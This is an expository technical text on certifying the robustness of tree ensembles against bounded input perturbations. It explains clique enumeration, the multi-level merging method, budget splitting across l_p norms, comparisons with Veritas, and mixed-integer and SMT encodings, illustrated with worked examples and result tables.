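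Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so the graph is K-partite, with one group of nodes per tree, and a clique can contain at most one leaf from each tree. Chen and colleagues show that the cliques with K leaves are exactly the combinations of leaves that some allowed input reaches. The decision question is then whether the leaf values in any of these cliques add up to a score of the other class. The leaves that the original input reaches already form one such clique, so the hard part is finding the clique with the most extreme sum.

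An edge means that two boxes overlap, whereas reachability requires a point that lies in all K boxes. Because the boxes have sides parallel to the axes, they all share a point whenever every two of them overlap. This is not true of most shapes. For example, three sticks laid out as a triangle cross in pairs, but no point belongs to all three.

**Lemma.** If every two of the boxes B_1, …, B_K overlap, then all of them share a point.

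*Proof.* Consider one feature first. Box B_i restricts it to an interval [l_i, r_i). Let L be the largest of the lower ends, and suppose it belongs to box B_m. For any other box B_i, the two intervals have a point in common. That point is at least L and below r_i, so L < r_i. Since l_i ≤ L as well, L lies in the interval of every box. (If all lower ends are minus infinity, any number below the smallest r_i will do.) Now choose such a value for each feature. Boxes restrict each feature separately, so the point with these values lies in every box. ∎

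The l_infinity ball is also a box, because each feature can range from x_j − ε to x_j + ε. The lemma therefore applies to the ball together with the K leaf boxes. If the leaf boxes overlap pairwise and each intersects the ball, some point in the ball lies in all of them.

In the four-tree example, any three trees can vote +1 together, but all four cannot. This does not contradict the lemma, because the region where a tree votes +1 is an L shape made of two boxes rather than a single box. Once we choose one +1 leaf from each tree, some pair of those leaves has no edge between them. For example, if trees 1 and 2 vote +1 because feature 1 is high, then tree 3 votes +1 only if feature 2 is high, and tree 4 only if it is low.

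The lemma also makes the cliques easy to list. Chen and colleagues' algorithm compares each leaf of the first tree with each leaf of the second. Whenever two boxes overlap, it stores their intersection, which is again a box, and treats it as a single leaf in the comparison with the third tree. With a radius large enough to reach every leaf, the four trees have 3^4 = 81 combinations of leaves. The algorithm keeps three boxes after the second tree and four after each of the third and fourth, and needs 9 + 9 + 12 = 30 comparisons. The final four boxes are the combinations of low and high values.

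### Few trees or few features

If each of the K trees has at most n leaves and there are d features, Chen and colleagues bound the time for exact verification by

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf from every tree. It is polynomial when the number of trees is fixed.

The second term comes from the geometry of the graph. The boxicity of a graph is the smallest number of dimensions in which its nodes can be drawn as boxes that overlap exactly when the nodes share an edge. The leaf graph has boxicity at most d because the leaves are boxes in d dimensions. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that a graph with N nodes and boxicity d has only O((2N)^d) maximum cliques. The leaf graph has at most Kn nodes, so this term is polynomial when the number of features, d, is fixed.

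A direct count explains the second term and improves on it. The thresholds on each feature cut its range into intervals, and together these intervals divide the input space into a grid. All inputs in one cell of the grid pass the same tests and reach the same leaves, so a verifier needs to evaluate each cell only once. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 thresholds, so the whole ensemble has at most K(n − 1). The number of cells is largest when the features share the thresholds equally, which gives at most

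(1 + K(n − 1)/d)^d

cells. The table applies all three expressions to ordinarily trained models from Chen and colleagues' experiments, assuming that every tree has as many leaves as its maximum depth allows.

| Model | K | d | n | n^K | (2Kn)^d | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 10 | 64 | 2 × 10^7 | 10^27 | 10^14 |
| diabetes | 20 | 8 | 32 | 10^30 | 7 × 10^24 | 10^15 |
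| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 784 | 16 | 10^1204 | 10^3532 | 10^1022 |

A computer can list all 17 million leaf combinations of the breast-cancer model. The diabetes model has few features, but its 20 trees split them into too many grid cells to search in full. These counts are upper bounds, since a small radius rules out many leaves before the search begins, but no plausible reduction would make full enumeration feasible for the MNIST model. For ensembles of this size, Chen and colleagues group the trees to avoid full enumeration, and other verifiers use a mixed-integer encoding.

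The exponent in the running time probably has to depend on the number of trees, K. Ordyniak and colleagues show this with another reduction from the clique problem, this time with few but large trees. They divide the vertices into k groups and look for a clique with one vertex from each. For every two groups, one tree votes +1 only if the input selects exactly one vertex from each and an edge joins them. There are k(k − 1)/2 such trees, and the ensemble has one fewer trees that always vote −1, so the majority is +1 only if every pair's tree votes +1. The total number of trees depends only on k, so a verification algorithm whose exponent did not depend on K would give a clique algorithm whose exponent did not depend on k. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in the number of trees. This reduction runs in the opposite direction to that of Chen and colleagues, who turn verification into a clique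 problem.

The exponent matters less if the trees are small. Bassan and colleagues point out that when the number of leaves per tree is at most a constant, n^K depends only on K, so the l_0 problem is in FPT. Ten trees of depth two have at most 4^10 combinations of leaves, about a million, however many features the data have. But the MAX-2-SAT reduction shows that limiting the size of the trees without limiting their number does not help.

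Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones for computing explanations. The bound on verification is also lower for a few deep trees. An ensemble with 1,024 leaves has about 262,000 leaf combinations if it consists of two trees with 512 leaves each, but 4^256 if it consists of 256 trees with four leaves each. These are worst-case counts, and the number of reachable combinations can be far smaller.

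### When the ball is not a box

The lemma needs the set of allowed inputs to be a box, which holds only for l_infinity. Take an l_1 ball of radius 1 around the origin and three leaves from different trees, with these boxes:

- feature 1 is at least 0.4,
- feature 2 is at least 0.4,
- feature 3 is at least 0.4.

An attacker can reach any two of these leaves at once with a perturbation of size 0.8. Reaching all three takes a perturbation of size 1.2, which exceeds the radius, so the points that all three boxes share, such as (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), lie outside the ball. Wang and colleagues also give a counterexample under l_1 and note that the lemma does not extend to general l_p balls.

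The same thing happens for every finite p above 0. With a radius of 1 and a common threshold a, any two regions are reachable together but all three are not whenever

2a^p ≤ 1 < 3a^p.

Under l_2, the attacker can change any two of the three features, but not all three, when the thresholds are between about 0.58 and 0.71. For p = 10 this range narrows to about 0.90 to 0.93, and it disappears as p approaches infinity. Under l_0, a radius of two features has the same effect.

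Checking triples of leaves instead of pairs would not solve the problem. If the l_1 radius is 1 and each of 20 features has a threshold 0.052 away from the input, an attacker can cross any 19 thresholds with a perturbation of l_1 norm 0.988, but crossing all 20 requires 1.04. Any rule that checks only smaller groups of leaves can miss such a conflict.

Wang and colleagues therefore keep the graph but add a test. For each clique, they intersect the boxes of its leaves and compute the distance from the input to this intersection, using the nearest-point formula for a single tree. They discard the clique if the distance exceeds ε. The test takes O(d) steps in any l_p norm because the intersection is itself a box.

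In the running example at an l_1 radius of 0.5, a verifier without this test would accept all eight combinations of leaves and get the same loose bound of −9 as when it treats the features separately. The test discards the four combinations that cross two or more thresholds, which leaves the exact lowest score of 1. A verifier without the test would still be sound, because the extra combinations it includes are only ones the attacker cannot reach.

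A verifier can also apply the test while merging trees. As with the branches of a single tree, it can discard a partial combination as soon as its distance exceeds the radius.

Verification remains polynomial for a fixed number of trees and whole-number p, because the test adds only a factor of d to the work per combination. It also remains polynomial for a fixed number of features. Each cell of the grid is a box, so the verifier can compute each cell's score and distance from the input, then check whether any cell of the other class lies within the radius. For p = 1/2, comparing the distance with the radius involves a sum of square roots, but fixing the number of features also fixes the number of roots, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for that case. The smallest distance to any cell of the other class is r*, the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation, so a single pass over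 the grid finds r* without a binary search.

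## The multi-level method for tree ensembles

Chen and colleagues designed a multi-level method that lists reachable combinations of leaves only within small groups of trees, then adds up the lowest value from each group. It is a compromise between listing every reachable combination across the whole ensemble, which is exact but soon becomes infeasible, and taking the worst leaf of each tree separately, which is fast but ignores all conflicts between trees. The method enlarges the groups for as long as time and memory allow. Wang and colleagues extended it from l_infinity to the other l_p norms.

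In this section, T is the number of trees in the ensemble and K is the number of trees the method merges at a time. Chen and colleagues swap the two letters. The input again belongs to the positive class, so the verifier needs a lower bound on the score.

### The algorithm

1. Compute the box of every leaf, and discard the leaves whose boxes lie further than ε from the input.
2. Split the T trees into groups of K.
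3. In each group, list every combination of one leaf per tree whose boxes overlap, which is a clique in the leaf graph. Store the common box of each combination and the sum of its leaf values.
4. Treat each group as one virtual tree. Its leaves are the stored boxes, and their values are the stored sums.
5. Group and merge the virtual trees in the same way, until the method has completed L levels.
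6. Add up the lowest value of each remaining virtual tree. If the total is above 0, the model is robust at the input. Otherwise the input remains undecided.

The same merging procedure works at every level because the intersection of several boxes is also a box. After L levels, a virtual tree covers up to K^L original trees. With L = 0, the method just sums the worst cases of the individual trees, a bound that Chen and colleagues attribute to an earlier verifier. Once a single virtual tree remains, its lowest value is the exact lowest score.

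The published listing starts from all leaves and omits step 1, which appears only in the text of the paper. Without that step, the program would bound the score over all inputs instead of those near x. It could then certify only an ensemble that gives every input the same class.

As an example, take the input (0.3, 0.3), an l_1 radius of 0.3 and four trees of depth one. Each tree outputs 2 at the input, so the score is 8, and each falls to −3 under one condition:

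| Tree | Outputs −3 if | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | feature 1 is at least 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | feature 1 is below 0.1 | just over 0.2 |
| 3 | feature 2 is at least 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | feature 2 is below 0.1 | just over 0.2 |

Before any merging, each tree can reach its −3 leaf, so the bound is −12. With K = 2, the first level merges trees 1 and 2, and trees 3 and 4. Feature 1 cannot be high and low at once, so at most one tree in the first pair can reach its −3 leaf, and the pair's lowest value is −3 + 2 = −1. The same holds for the second pair, so the total is −2. The second level merges the two pairs. Reaching a −3 leaf in both pairs would take a change of at least 0.4, so only one of the four trees can reach its −3 leaf. The lowest score is 8 − 5 = 3, and the model is robust.

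### Why the method can stop at any level

To see that the bound is sound, take any allowed perturbation δ. The input x + δ reaches one leaf in each tree, and the boxes of these leaves all contain x + δ. Step 1 keeps these leaves because x + δ lies within the radius. Within each group they overlap, so the method lists their combination. The lowest value of the group is therefore at most the sum of the values that x + δ receives from its trees. Adding up all the groups gives

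lowest value of group 1 + … + lowest value of group m ≤ F(x + δ).

This holds for every allowed δ, so the bound never exceeds the true lowest score.

Merging groups of trees at each level can raise the lower bound but never reduce it. Each leaf of a merged group consists of one leaf from each of the smaller groups, so its value is at least the sum of the smaller groups' minimum values, and so is the minimum over all merged leaves. A verifier that runs out of time can use the bound from the last level it completed.

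Neither argument requires groups of equal size. If merging every group would take too much memory, a verifier can merge only some of them and still get a sound bound. The published method always merges every group in a level.

However, the second argument applies only when one grouping is formed by merging groups of the other, so it does not guarantee that groups of three give a better bound than groups of two. In the example under l_infinity, also at radius 0.3, the pairs give −2. Merging trees 1, 2 and 3 and leaving tree 4 on its own gives a worse bound of −4 − 3 = −7.

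For a fixed grouping, increasing the radius ε can only add leaves, so the bound never rises. A binary search over ε therefore finds the largest radius the method can certify, which is a lower bound on r*.

### Testing each clique against the l_p ball

For norms other than l_infinity, step 3 also needs the distance test from the previous section. Wang and colleagues keep a combination only if its common box lies within l_p distance ε of the input.

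The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses the test. For finite p above 0, it computes the p-th power of the distance and returns "false" if this value is smaller than ε^p and "true" otherwise. The calling routine keeps the combinations that return "true", so it would keep the unreachable ones and discard almost all the reachable ones. The test should return "false" if the value is greater than ε^p and "true" otherwise, which agrees with the paper's main text.

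In the example, trees 1 and 3 have four combinations of leaves, at l_1 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 from the input. With a radius of 0.3, the first three are reachable, but the printed test would wrongly discard them, including the one that the unchanged input reaches, and keep only the fourth. For trees 1 and 2, every combination is reachable, so the test would discard them all. A verifier that computes its minimum over the remaining combinations can easily issue a false certificate.

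For l_0, the program should compare the number of changed features with the number allowed, and for l_infinity it should compare the largest gap with ε. With this test, the soundness proof holds for every norm, because the common box of the leaves that x + δ reaches contains x + δ, which is within the radius. The final level also remains exact, except for ties, where a box lies at a distance of exactly ε.

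### Two reasons why the bound can be too low

Different groups can reach their lowest values at incompatible inputs. For example, one group may be lowest when feature 1 is high and another when it is low. This can happen in every norm.

For norms other than l_infinity, the bound can also be loose because the method tests each combination against the full radius. Each group can use the whole perturbation budget as if the other groups used none of it, so with ten groups, the bound may allow for an attacker who uses the budget ten times.

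The choice of groups determines which of these problems the merging removes:

| Groups in the example | Bound under l_1 | Bound under l_infinity |
|---|---|---|
| each tree alone | −12 | −12 |
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | −2 | −12 |
| 1 with 2 and 3, 4 alone | −2 | −7 |
| all four together | 3 | −2 |

In the second row, each pair contains the trees that test the same feature. This removes every contradiction, so the bound is exact under l_infinity, where the features do not share a budget. Under l_1 it is still 5 too low, because each pair uses 0.2 of the budget, and together they exceed the limit of 0.3. In the third row, each pair combines trees that test different features. Under l_1, the budget is too small to lower the outputs of both trees in a pair, so the bound again improves to −2. Under l_infinity, merging does not improve the bound, because the features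 do not share a budget and all the contradictions are between pairs.

More generally, the l_infinity bound is exact if no two groups test the same feature and the method has fully merged the trees within each group. Merging such groups with each other would only waste memory. It therefore makes sense to put trees that test the same features in the same group.

A better bound on the score does not always certify a larger radius. In the example under l_1, merging into pairs raises the bound from −12 to −2 at radius 0.3, but both bounds certify only radii below 0.2. The full merge certifies every radius below r* = 0.4.

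### Linking neighbouring groups

Chen and colleagues also describe a way to remove some contradictions without merging any further. They arrange the groups in a row and require the leaves chosen from neighbouring groups to overlap. For a leaf i of group k with value v_i, let P(i) be the lowest total over the first k groups that ends in i:

P(i) = v_i + min P(j),

where j runs over the leaves of group k − 1 whose boxes overlap that of i. In the first group, P(i) is just v_i. The lowest P(i) in the last group is the new bound. It is sound because the leaves that a real input reaches all overlap, so they satisfy the weaker requirement that only neighbours overlap. It is also at least as high as the plain sum of the groups' lowest values, because the requirement can only remove combinations.

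If the example's trees are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, this calculation gives −2 before any merging. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, it gives −12 because no two neighbouring trees test the same feature.

In practice, the gains vary by dataset. On models trained for robustness, with K and L unchanged, the links raised the certified radius from 89% to 97% of the exact value on the ijcnn1 dataset, and from 75% to 82% on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. They made no difference on Fashion-MNIST or the spam dataset webspam. Comparing leaves between neighbouring groups tripled the running time on HIGGS, from 1.4 to 4.3 seconds per input. On covtype, a forest-cover dataset, smaller groups with links gave a better bound in less time than larger groups without them.

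### Dividing the budget among the groups

The dynamic programming table for stumps shares one budget among the features, so it is natural to try the same with groups of trees. For finite p above 0, let H_i(c) be the lowest value of group i among the leaves whose distance from the input, raised to the power p, is at most c. The proposed bound is

min [H_1(c_1) + … + H_m(c_m)] over all splits with c_1 + … + c_m ≤ ε^p.

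This bound is sound if no two groups test the same feature. For an allowed perturbation δ, let c_i be the sum of |δ_j|^p over the features that group i tests. No feature counts twice, so the c_i add up to at most ε^p. The boxes of group i restrict only its own features, so the p-th power of the l_p distance from x to the box of the leaf that x + δ reaches is at most c_i. Hence H_i(c_i) is at most the group's value at x + δ, and the sum of H_i(c_i) over the groups is at most F(x + δ).

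In the example, trees 1 and 2 use only feature 1, and trees 3 and 4 use only feature 2. The lowest value of each pair is 4 if its share of the budget is below 0.2 and −1 if its share is larger. A budget of 0.3 can bring only one pair down to −1, so the bound is −1 + 4 = 3. This is the exact lowest score, and finding it does not require merging the pairs. A program can compute the split with the rounded table for stumps, as long as it rounds down the share needed to reach each leaf.

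When groups share a feature, the same calculation can produce false certificates, because it counts a change to that feature once for every group, although the attacker makes it only once. Suppose tree 2 also falls to −3 when feature 1 is at least 0.5, and the groups are trees 1 and 3, and trees 2 and 4. Each group now needs 0.2 of the budget to reach −1. Counted separately, the two changes exceed the budget of 0.3, so the calculation gives a lowest score of 3 and certifies the input. But raising feature 1 by 0.2 lowers both trees 1 and 2, which brings the score to −2.

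Trees in different groups may test the same feature without causing this problem, provided that the attacker can exploit it in at most one group. The attacker can change a test's outcome only if its threshold lies within ε of the input's value, so a verifier can check for each input whether any feature has such thresholds in two groups. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* guarantees the condition in advance by requiring different trees' thresholds on the same feature to be more than 2ε apart. No input value can then be within ε of thresholds from two trees, so each feature can affect at most one tree, and the budget can be divided tree by tree.

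For other ensembles, the verifier can divide the perturbation of a shared feature among the groups that test it. If n_j groups test feature j, only 1/n_j of the p-th power of each group's gap in that feature counts toward the budget. For any real perturbation, these amounts add up to at most |δ_j|^p, so the bound remains sound. With the changed tree 2, raising feature 1 uses 0.1 of the budget in each group, both groups fit into the budget, and the bound is the correct −2. However, the bound can be looser with this method. For the original four trees, grouped as 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, it is −2 although the exact score is 3.

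In the published l_p method, Wang and colleagues add up the groups' worst values without dividing the budget among the groups. This is sound regardless of which features the groups share.

### Experiments under l_infinity

Chen and colleagues tested the method on gradient-boosted ensembles of 4 to 1,000 trees on nine datasets. For each dataset, they verified one ordinarily trained model and one trained for robustness. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1, used a ten-step binary search to find the largest radius the method could certify for each input, and averaged these radii over 500 inputs. They compared the method with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact solver, which computes r*. The table shows results for the models trained for robustness. The fifth column is the average certified radius divided by the average r*, and the times are per input and include the whole binary search.

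| Dataset | Trees | K | L | Certified radius / r* | Multi-level time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 s | 0.009 s |
| diabetes | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.006 s | 0.034 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 s | 2.5 s |
| covtype | 80 | 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 4.8 s | 305 s |
| webspam | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 s | 84 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 12.6 s | 615 s |
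| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 18 s | 41 min |
| HIGGS | 300 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.4 s | 59 min |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 3.7 s | 92 s |

The paper's main example is the MNIST model with 200 trees. At an l_infinity radius of 0.2, the method verified 78% of the test images, a verified error of 22%. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the exact solver. For each image, the verifier has to rule out a change to any of the nine wrong digits.

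The ratios for covtype, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HIGGS are approximate. The exact solver was so slow on these models that Chen and colleagues ran it on 50 inputs instead of 500, so the two averages cover different sets of inputs.

Small groups already give a useful bound. None of these runs merged more than nine trees into one group, and for the ordinarily trained models the certified radius was between 66% and 100% of r*. Chen and colleagues also tried a common shortcut for exact solvers, which allows fractional values for certain variables that should be whole numbers. On the robust MNIST model, this shortcut certified an average radius of 0.019, compared with 0.253 for the multi-level method, and took 515 seconds per image.

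Chen and colleagues also varied the number of trees on ijcnn1 and found that their method's running time grew more slowly than the exact solver's. Exact verification still scales badly when run on newer software. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) timed exact verification with the solver SCIP and found that the times grew exponentially, or like a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. The only exceptions were small or simple datasets, where depth made no clear difference.

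### Experiments under l_1

Wang and colleagues tested the extended method on ensembles of 20 trees, which they trained for l_infinity robustness with Andriushchenko and Hein's method. They used K = 3 and L = 2, so the final groups contained nine, nine and two trees.

| Dataset | l_1 radius | Exact error | Multi-level error | Exact time | Multi-level time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 8.03% | 8.03% | 36 ms | 12 ms |
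| diabetes | 0.05 | 33.12% | 33.12% | 27 ms | 12 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 91 ms | 11 ms |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 4.20% | 4.20% | 88 ms | 11 ms |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 8.60% | 8.80% | 98 ms | 12 ms |

The method was about 2 to 8 times faster than the exact solver. Their verified errors differed only for MNIST 2 vs. 6, by about four of the 1,990 test images.

These models are small, and the radii are the same modest ones as in the stump experiments, so an attacker can probably again cross only a few thresholds at a time. Letting each of the three groups use the whole perturbation budget should therefore loosen the bound only slightly. It could loosen the bound much more at an l_1 radius of 1, or with hundreds of trees in dozens of groups, but the experiment does not test either case.

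### Choosing K and L

For a given order of the trees, the final bound depends only on which trees end up in the same group, and therefore on K^L, the number of trees in a final group. Merging four trees at once (K = 4, L = 1) gives the same bound as merging pairs in two rounds (K = 2, L = 2). The advantage of K = 2 is that it also gives a bound for the pairs, which may already be enough.

If each tree has n reachable leaves, a final group can have up to n^(K^L) combinations. With K = 2, each further level squares this bound. The actual number is usually far lower, because leaves from different trees can contradict each other and the radius is limited, but it still grows abruptly. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, measured the running time on ten covtype inputs with K = 2. Two levels took 0.43 seconds on average and three levels took 11 seconds.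 Four levels exceeded the memory limit of 8 gigabytes and produced no result.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two 20-tree models, with K from 2 to 4 and up to six levels. The certified radius approached r* as L increased, and larger values of K gave tighter bounds at each level.

For a fixed radius, a reasonable procedure is to start with K = 2 and no merging, and to add a level only for inputs that remain undecided. Before each new level, the verifier can intersect the boxes of the leaves that produced the current bound. If the intersection contains a point within the radius, that point changes the class, and the model is not robust. In the example under l_infinity, the two pairs reach −2 with both features at 0.5, an allowed input, so the second level is unnecessary. Under l_1, the same point lies at distance 0.4, outside the radius, so the verifier has to continue. If memory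 runs out before the input is decided, the verifier can try the links between neighbouring groups or pass the input to an exact solver.

### Comparison with Veritas

Devos and colleagues developed a competing verifier, Veritas, which builds combinations one tree at a time and always extends the most promising one. They make three criticisms of the multi-level method, which they call Merge. Its steps are coarse, because an ensemble of T trees allows at most about log₂ T levels and memory often runs out after two or three. It cannot identify in advance which merges will improve the bound, so much of its computation is wasted. Finally, it produces a concrete class-changing input only if it merges all the trees.

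The last two criticisms apply more to the published algorithm than to the underlying idea. Checking whether the lowest leaves overlap can produce a concrete input earlier, and merging only some of the groups would allow smaller steps. But a verifier would still need a rule for choosing which groups to merge, and Veritas has such a rule built in.

For the comparison, Devos and colleagues trained ordinary models with the same tree counts and depths that Chen and colleagues had used. The percentages are the average certified l_infinity radius as a share of r*.

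| Dataset | Multi-level radius | Veritas radius | Multi-level time | Veritas time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 56.9% | 99.2% | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 37 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 90.8% | 0.25 s | 6.5 s | 85 s |
| HIGGS | 46.3% | 88.1% | 2.9 s | 1.5 s | 2,640 s |
| ijcnn1 | 90% | 99.5% | 2.8 s | 0.33 s | 9.3 s |
| MNIST | 83.5% | 85.5% | 4.3 s | 2.2 s | 30 s |
| webspam | 68.5% | 94.7% | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 36 s |
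| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.07 s | 1.6 s | 0.66 s |

Veritas certified a larger average radius on all seven datasets and was faster on four. The multi-level method was much faster on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST 2 vs. 6. Devos and colleagues explain that its first level removes many combinations with little computation, before the number of cliques grows too large. The multi-level method's running time is harder to predict, with a standard deviation on covtype of 32 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for Veritas.

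The exact verification times are much shorter than those reported in 2019. For ordinarily trained models of the same size, Chen and colleagues reported 367 seconds on MNIST and 23 seconds on MNIST 2 vs. 6, while Devos and colleagues reported 30 and 0.66 seconds. The models and computers differ, but Devos and colleagues also credit improvements in commercial solvers. The multi-level method's speedup over exact verification is correspondingly smaller, at 7 times on MNIST and 9 times on MNIST 2 vs. 6. On HIGGS it is still more than 900 times faster, although it certifies less than half of r*.

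In an earlier preprint with the same title, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) compared individual score bounds on an MNIST model with 50 trees, using 1,260 binary searches of ten steps each. Veritas gave a better bound at every step, and at 98% of steps it reached the multi-level method's best bound sooner. But it certified a larger radius in only 15.5% of cases and the same radius in the rest, because each step of a binary search uses only the sign of the bound.

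## Exact solvers and the reporting of results

Some inputs remain undecided after every bound that is practical to compute, because the lower bound on the score is 0 or below but no attack has changed the class. Only a complete method can settle these cases. The exact figures in the earlier comparisons came from mixed-integer linear programs, which minimise a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues showed how to write the search for the smallest class-changing perturbation in this form.

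### Variables, constraints and objective

The program describes a perturbed input by the tests it passes and the leaves it reaches. Its variables are:

- a predicate variable q for each distinct test "x_j < b", equal to 1 if the perturbed input passes the test and 0 if it does not. Trees that test the same feature at the same threshold share one variable.
- a leaf variable y for each leaf, between 0 and 1, which ends up as 1 for the leaf that the perturbed input reaches and 0 for all others.
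- for l_infinity only, a variable r for the size of the perturbation.

For an input of the positive class, there are five kinds of constraints:

1. If b_1 < … < b_K are the thresholds on one feature, then q_1 ≤ … ≤ q_K, because a value below one threshold is also below every higher one.
2. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
3. At the root of each tree, q equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "below" side, and 1 − q equals the sum on the other side.
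4. At every other node, q is at least the sum on the "below" side and at most 1 minus the sum on the other side.
5. The sum of all leaf variables, each multiplied by its leaf's value, is at most 0.

The fourth constraint is weaker than the third because the input may never reach the node. In that case both sums are 0, and q can take whichever value the rest of the program requires. Once every q is 0 or 1, the constraints leave exactly one possible leaf per tree. The leaf variables can therefore be continuous, which gives the solver fewer variables to branch on.

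The predicate variables also determine the cost of the perturbation. They show which interval each feature lies in, and the cheapest move into an interval stops at its nearer end. Suppose the thresholds above a feature's original value lie at distances a_1 < … < a_m. The cost of raising the feature is

a_1^p (1 − q_1) + (a_2^p − a_1^p)(1 − q_2) + … + (a_m^p − a_(m−1)^p)(1 − q_m).

Crossing a threshold above the original value changes its q from 1 to 0 and adds the resulting increase in the pth power of the distance to the objective. After i crossings, these terms sum to a_i^p. For thresholds at or below the original value, a crossing changes q from 0 to 1, so q replaces 1 − q. The distances are constants, so the objective is linear in the predicate variables for every finite p above 0.

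For l_0, only the nearest threshold on each side of the original value has a weight, and that weight is 1. For l_infinity, the program computes the size of each feature's perturbation with p = 1, requires it to be at most r, and minimises r.

The published equations for these weights contain two small errors. An index shifts by one partway through the list, and the small amount that should be added to the distance when a feature's value decreases has the wrong sign. The formula above avoids both errors.

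### The program for a small tree

The example tree from the discussion of single trees tests feature 1 at 0.6. It then tests feature 2, at 0.7 if feature 1 is below 0.6 and at 0.5 otherwise. Let the positive leaves A and C have the value 1 and the negative leaves B and D the value −1. The input (0.3, 0.1) reaches A. With q_1 for "feature 1 is below 0.6", q_2 for "feature 2 is below 0.5" and q_3 for "feature 2 is below 0.7", the constraints are:

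| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| q_2 ≤ q_3 | order of the thresholds on feature 2 |
| y_A + y_B + y_C + y_D = 1 | one leaf |
| y_A + y_B = q_1 = 1 − (y_C + y_D) | root |
| y_A ≤ q_3 ≤ 1 − y_B | left node |
| y_C ≤ q_2 ≤ 1 − y_D | right node |
| y_A − y_B + y_C − y_D ≤ 0 | changed class |

Only the objective depends on the norm:

| Norm | Minimise | Cost of B | Cost of D | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
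| l_0 | (1 − q_1) + (1 − q_2) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| l_1 | 0.3(1 − q_1) + 0.4(1 − q_2) + 0.2(1 − q_3) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| l_2 | 0.09(1 − q_1) + 0.16(1 − q_2) + 0.2(1 − q_3) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| l_infinity | r, where 0.3(1 − q_1) ≤ r and 0.4(1 − q_2) + 0.2(1 − q_3) ≤ r | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The l_2 program minimises the squared distance, so r* is the square root of its result. All four values match the distances computed earlier from the boxes.

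A solver usually starts by allowing fractional values for q. Under l_1, this gives a lower bound of 0.225. It then branches on one variable at a time. With q_1 = 1 the bound rises to 0.3, and with q_1 = 0 it rises to 0.5. In the first branch, q_3 = 1 rules out leaf B and leaves no way to change the class, while q_3 = 0 leads to B at a cost of 0.6. At this point r* must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. In the second branch, the only solution is leaf D at 0.7, so r* is 0.6. A solver that runs out of time still gives a valid interval for r*, from the lowest bound among the open branches to the cost of the best solution found so far.

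If the radius ε is fixed, the solver can check whether any solution has an objective value of at most ε^p instead of finding the minimum. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* describes this check as potentially much easier. Before the solver starts, the verifier can also fix every predicate variable whose threshold no perturbation within that radius can cross, which removes most of the program when the radius is small.

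Extra linear constraints can exclude impossible inputs. Many datasets represent a category with K binary features, exactly one of which is 1. Let q_i be 1 if feature i is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The constraint q_1 + … + q_K = K − 1 then prevents the attacker from choosing no category or more than one.

### Satisfiability solvers, refinement and search

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula that may contain arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. VeriGB, from *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), translates a boosted model and the robustness property into such formulas, and the solver either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. Linear arithmetic can express l_infinity and l_1 limits directly. For l_2, a formula can use the precomputed squared distance to each interval, as the mixed-integer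 program does.

Two other tools, VoTE and Silva, work with whole regions of inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, give VoTE's algorithm:

1. Start with the box of all allowed inputs.
2. Compute a range that contains every output the ensemble can produce in the box.
3. If the range shows that the property holds, return "pass". If it shows a violation, return "fail".
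4. Otherwise pick a tree that the algorithm has not yet used, cut the box along the boxes of that tree's leaves, and repeat from step 2 for each piece.

In the three-stump running example, at an l_infinity radius of 0.45, B and C can cross their thresholds but A cannot. The score ranges from −2 to 8, so the first check is inconclusive. Cutting along B's threshold gives one piece with scores from 3 to 8, which passes, and one with scores from −2 to 3. Cutting the second piece along C's threshold isolates the inputs with a score of −2, so the model is not robust. Once every tree has been used, each remaining piece has a single score, so the algorithm always reaches a decision given enough time. It cuts at most once per tree along any path, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees.

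Silva also starts from a region of inputs. As *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains, Silva stacks the trees into one, so that each leaf of one tree becomes the root of the next, and looks for the leaves that the region can reach. The stacked tree can be enormous, and Silva relies on several optimisations to search it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) lists both tools as complete for trees whose nodes test one feature each.

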